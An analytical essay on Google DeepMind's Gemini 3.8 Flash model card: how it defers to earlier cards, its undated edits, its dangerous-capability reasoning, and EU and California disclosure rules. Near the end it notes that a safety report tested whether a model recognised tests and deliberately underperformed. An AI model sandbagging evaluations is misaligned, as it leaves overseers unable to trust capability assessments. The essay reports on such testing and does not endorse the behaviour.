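Google DeepMind appears to have followed its own rule, which lets the company judge when a new full assessment is needed. The comparison model was also unusually recent, since Google released 3.8 Flash 20 days after 3.7 Flash, whereas 3.6 Flash relied on results for a model from five months earlier. A full assessment requires expert red teaming and studies with human participants, and repeating it every three weeks could leave less time to do it well.

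Google also added safeguards without waiting for a model to reach a CCL. *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* said that Google was continuing to improve the coverage and robustness of its frontier safeguards, and 3.8 Flash shipped with protections against CBRN misuse and cyber offence. If Google DeepMind had slightly misjudged the model's capabilities, someone trying to misuse it would still have to get past these protections.

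These safeguards reduce the risk but do not support the claim that 3.8 Flash reaches no dangerous-capability threshold. If the model had reached a capability level, the safeguards alone would not be enough under the FSF, because Google DeepMind would have to test how well they work against that particular risk. The 3.8 card reports no tests of the safeguards.

The argument is reasonable for harmful manipulation and machine learning R&D, where 3.7 Flash was below the alert thresholds and Google DeepMind had tested it only weeks before. For CBRN and cyber, the argument depends on how far 3.7 Flash was from the CCLs and on what the company checked in 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind could have removed much of the doubt about cyber by testing 3.8 Flash directly and reporting the result, which took one sentence in the 3.6 card.

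## What the card leaves to earlier cards

For training data, the Gemini 3.8 Flash card refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card. The references continue through the cards for 3.6, 3.5 and 3 Flash to the Gemini 3 Pro card, from November 2025. Of the six cards, only the 3 Pro card describes the training data, architecture, safety policies and rules on acceptable use. The 3 Flash card repeats the hardware and software details from the 3 Pro card.

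The dates in the table come from Google DeepMind's index of model cards.

| Card | Index date | Training data | Hardware | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | See 3.7 Flash | See 3.7 Flash | March 2026, or January 2025 in some domains |
| 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | See 3.6 Flash | See 3.6 Flash | March 2026, or January 2025 in some domains |
| 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | See 3.5 Flash | See 3.5 Flash | March 2026 |
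| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | See 3 Flash | See 3 Flash | See 3 Flash |
| 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | See 3 Pro | Described | See 3 Pro |
| 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Described | Described | January 2025 |

### What the Gemini 3 Pro card contains

Google DeepMind pre-trained 3 Pro on a large general collection of web documents, text, code, images, audio and video. It then post-trained the model on examples of instructions, records of which answers people preferred, and data for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results. Some of this data involved multi-step reasoning and proving theorems.

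The card lists these sources:

- public datasets that anyone can download;
- material that web crawlers collected;
- data under commercial licences;
- data from users of Google's products, including their conversations with the model, subject to Google's terms and the users' settings;
- other datasets that Google acquires or produces in its business, or gets from its workforce;
- synthetic data, which AI models generate.

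The list covers almost any data an AI company could use. It gives no amounts or proportions and doesn't name the datasets or the Google products that supply user data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI developers on openness, gave Google a zero on a question about which of its products supply the most user data for training.

To prepare the data, Google removed duplicates, followed robots.txt (a file website owners use to tell crawlers what not to access) and filtered for quality and safety. The safety filters removed some pornographic and violent material, as well as material that violates child sexual abuse laws. Google DeepMind applied these filters "on a case-by-case basis" and does not say how much material they removed.

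The model is a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. A transformer is the standard type of neural network for language models. In a mixture-of-experts version, only a few of the network's many parts, called "experts", process each token, so a very large model can need less computation to run than its size suggests. The card does not give the number of parameters or experts. Google trained the model on its own chips, called TPUs, with the software JAX and ML Pathways.

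Google's safety policies cover six kinds of content:

1. child sexual abuse and exploitation;
2. hate speech;
3. dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions that could cause real-world harm;
4. harassment;
5. sexually explicit content;
6. medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus.

The content safety scores in the 3.8 card presumably measure violations of these policies, so an extra violation could be anything from poor medical advice to incitement to violence.

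The chain of references on acceptable use ends at Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which bars illegal, harmful and misleading uses, among others. The 3.8 card's line on acceptable use names the wrong model, but this matters little in practice because the policy applies to Google's generative AI generally.

The 3.8 Flash card no longer refers readers, even indirectly, to the main risks listed in the 3 Pro card. Google DeepMind named two: vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and possible degradation in conversations with many turns. The 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash cards had a section on risks and mitigations that referred readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. The 3.7 and 3.8 cards have no such section. Both mention work on jailbreak resistance under known limitations, but neither mentions long conversations, even though Google recommends 3.8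 Flash for agents that work through many steps.

### Whether the old descriptions still fit

Some of the text in the earlier cards is probably still accurate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reviews the documents for Argon, a frontier model Google announced four weeks after 3.8 Flash. It reports that Google kept its safety policies for Argon and also trained it on TPUs with JAX and ML Pathways. 3.8 Flash came between 3 Pro and Argon, so it is unlikely to differ on either point.

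The architecture is less certain because "based on" has no fixed meaning in these cards. Google DeepMind writes that 3 Flash is based on 3 Pro, but Flash models are smaller by design, so 3 Flash is very unlikely to be 3 Pro with extra training. Google may have trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one, a common technique called distillation. 3.8 Flash, however, could be 3.7 Flash with more training. According to its card, 3.7 Flash also has "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation", which no card explains. The 3 Pro card therefore probably gives the right general type of network for 3.8 Flash, but no details of the model itself.

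The 3 Pro card's description of the training data is clearly incomplete for 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind published that card in November 2025, but 3.8 Flash's training data covers some events up to March 2026.

Google DeepMind first gave the later cutoff, March 2026, in July for 3.6 Flash, without qualification. In August, the 3.7 card added that the model's knowledge might stop at January 2025 in some domains, and the 3.8 card repeats this. Google seems to have added newer data only in some domains. None of the cards names those domains, the source of the data or when in training Google used it. A company building a tax assistant on 3.8 Flash can't tell from the card whether the training data covers rules that changed in late 2025.

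The new data may well come from the same kinds of sources as the old. The categories in the 3 Pro card are broad enough to fit nearly any addition, including the cybersecurity training that Google mentioned at launch, so a reader learns almost nothing from them about what changed.

A single sentence on how the training data changed could have helped. Google DeepMind (2026) included one in its July 2026 card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model for robots that is based on 3.5 Flash. That card also refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card for more on the training data, but first states that Google added datasets "representing various embodied reasoning tasks", meaning tasks about the physical world. The description is vague, but readers can learn from it that the data changed and roughly how.

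The training-data line in the 3 Flash card mentions a different model, "Gemini 3 Pro Image". Together with the wrong model name in the 3.8 card, this suggests that Google DeepMind starts from an older card and edits it. These errors make it harder to know whether someone checked an unchanged sentence and found it still true, or copied it without checking.

### Edits without dates

Google also changes cards after publishing them. Copies of the 3.7 card from 15 August and 3 September are both dated "August 2026", but they differ. In the earlier copy, Google DeepMind described the model's algorithmic improvements and promised that its FSF report "will be published shortly". The later copy adds "support for agentic video understanding" to the description and complex video reasoning to the list of uses, and it links to the finished report.

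The index still lists 13 August as the date of the card's last update, but the edits must have been made later, because the old wording was still online on 15 August.

These edits are harmless. The safety scores and dangerous-capability results are the same in both copies, and a link to a finished report is an improvement. But the 3.8 card refers to the 3.7 card without specifying a version, so any edit to the 3.7 card can change what readers learn about 3.8 Flash. Edits to the four cards before that can do the same. If a regulator or customer later wants to know what Google disclosed about 3.8 Flash on release day, they'll need archived copies of all six cards.

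Google has dated its model cards more clearly before. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) carried the exact date 16 April 2025, and Google marked a revised version "Last updated: May 9, 2025", so readers comparing the two can see when the text changed. The May introduction, for example, omits the April sentence in which Google promised regular reports on dangerous-capability evaluations, "including one coming soon".

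The index can also record later updates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for a model that creates and edits video, has a publication date of May 2026, but the index lists an update on 27 August. Adding a date and a one-line list of changes to each card would solve most of the problem.

### The case for short cards

Referring readers to earlier cards has advantages when a company releases a model every few weeks. The 3.8 card came out on release day, so developers had the safety results as soon as they got access. New results are also easier to spot in a short card. If Google reprinted several pages about TPUs and data filtering each time, fewer readers might notice that multilingual safety had got worse. Keeping a description in one place also prevents slightly different versions from circulating.

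Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit, Fortune (2025) reported. Google called that claim "inaccurate". It published a six-page card in April, but an AI governance expert called the card's safety information "meager", according to Fortune.

Compared with that episode, the 3.8 card does well on timing, but its content is still open to objection. Google could fix much of this and keep the cards short. It could link directly to the card that holds the information, so that readers don't have to go through four others first, and state what it has added to the training data since that card.

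### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market. As TNW reported at the launch, it requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The technical documentation does not have to be public, but providers must keep it up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give a separate set of information to companies that build on the model. The short card for 3.8 Flash is therefore not evidence that Google's own records lack detail.

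In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a provider's further work on a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's life cycle. On that reading, an update such as 3.8 Flash need not count as a new model, and TNW may overstate the duty when it describes each release as "a compliance event".

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) similarly covers the whole "Gemini 3 Pro family" in a single document. The version of 2 July 2026 refers readers to the individual model cards for details of each model, but the 3.8 Flash card leads them back to the 3 Pro card.

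AIAL, a Dublin research group that studies AI accountability, gave a C to the summary for Gemma 4, one of Google's open models. The group found that Google often gave general information where the EU's template asks for specifics. It also noted that the Gemma summary barely differs from the one for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Providers must notify the Commission of such a model within two weeks. Google has not said whether any of its Flash models exceeds this computing threshold.

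If 3.8 Flash did, the EU's Code of Practice would become relevant. Google signed this voluntary code in July 2025. It offers a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full risk assessment. To use it, a developer must meet three conditions:

- It does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm.
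- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference between the models that could raise the risk.

If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to use outside evaluators for the risk in question or publish a summary of its safety report. The AI Office still receives a report.

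Google DeepMind reasoned similarly about 3.8 Flash under its own framework, but the Code is more specific about evidence because it makes benchmark scores part of the test. Because 3.8 Flash improved in coding and bioinformatics, it would qualify only if Google could show that the gains were minor or did not affect the risk. Google would make that argument to the AI Office, and the public might never see it.

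California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The report, which can be a model card, must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services non-public summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

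SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later modifications. It does not define "substantially modified". No public information shows that 3.8 Flash meets the threshold. If it does, the card supplies part of what the law requires, such as the intended uses and the type of output. The card does not list the supported languages, although Google could publish them elsewhere on its website.

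### Gemini 4 Argon and its successors

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's next frontier model on 30 September. Google first gave access to trusted cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program (The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Argon*), then widened it on 13 October (Monitorul de Galati, *Google lansează Gemini 4, o familie de patru modele AI*). The index also dates the Argon card 13 October, but it shows only the date of the latest update, so readers cannot tell from it whether the first users had a card two weeks earlier.

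The Argon card does not follow this pattern of deferring to earlier cards. Mowshowitz describes a 14-page document that directly covers training data, hardware, safety policies and a March 2026 knowledge cutoff. Google's separate 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about ten pages on CBRN risks, including testing by outside organisations and a section on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed.

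Mowshowitz welcomed the extra pages but wrote that he often found scores with "no way to tell what they meant". He also objected that Google compared Argon with 3.8 Flash on some measures and with 3.1 Pro on others, always in ways that favoured Argon.

Argon is the first model of a new generation, as 3 Pro was in November 2025, and 3 Pro also had a full card. How Google documents the models that build on Argon's generation is a better test of its habits. Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon all arrived between 10 and 18 November. Hindustan Times' *Google’s Gemini Hydrogen is a considerable leap for lighter, workhorse AI models* calls Hydrogen "perhaps the eventual successor" to 3.8 Flash, so Hydrogen's card is the closest comparison.

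Google's announcement of Neon already described the model's safety partly by comparison with a sibling model, Carbon. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reported Google's claim that Neon keeps "Carbon-level protections" against severe misuse and prompt injection. The announcement also gave an absolute score, a 99.2% pass rate on an internal test of honesty in agents. Neon replaces Argon after only seven weeks, so if Google again defers to earlier cards for the Gemini 4 models, readers may soon depend on the card of a model that Google has already retired.
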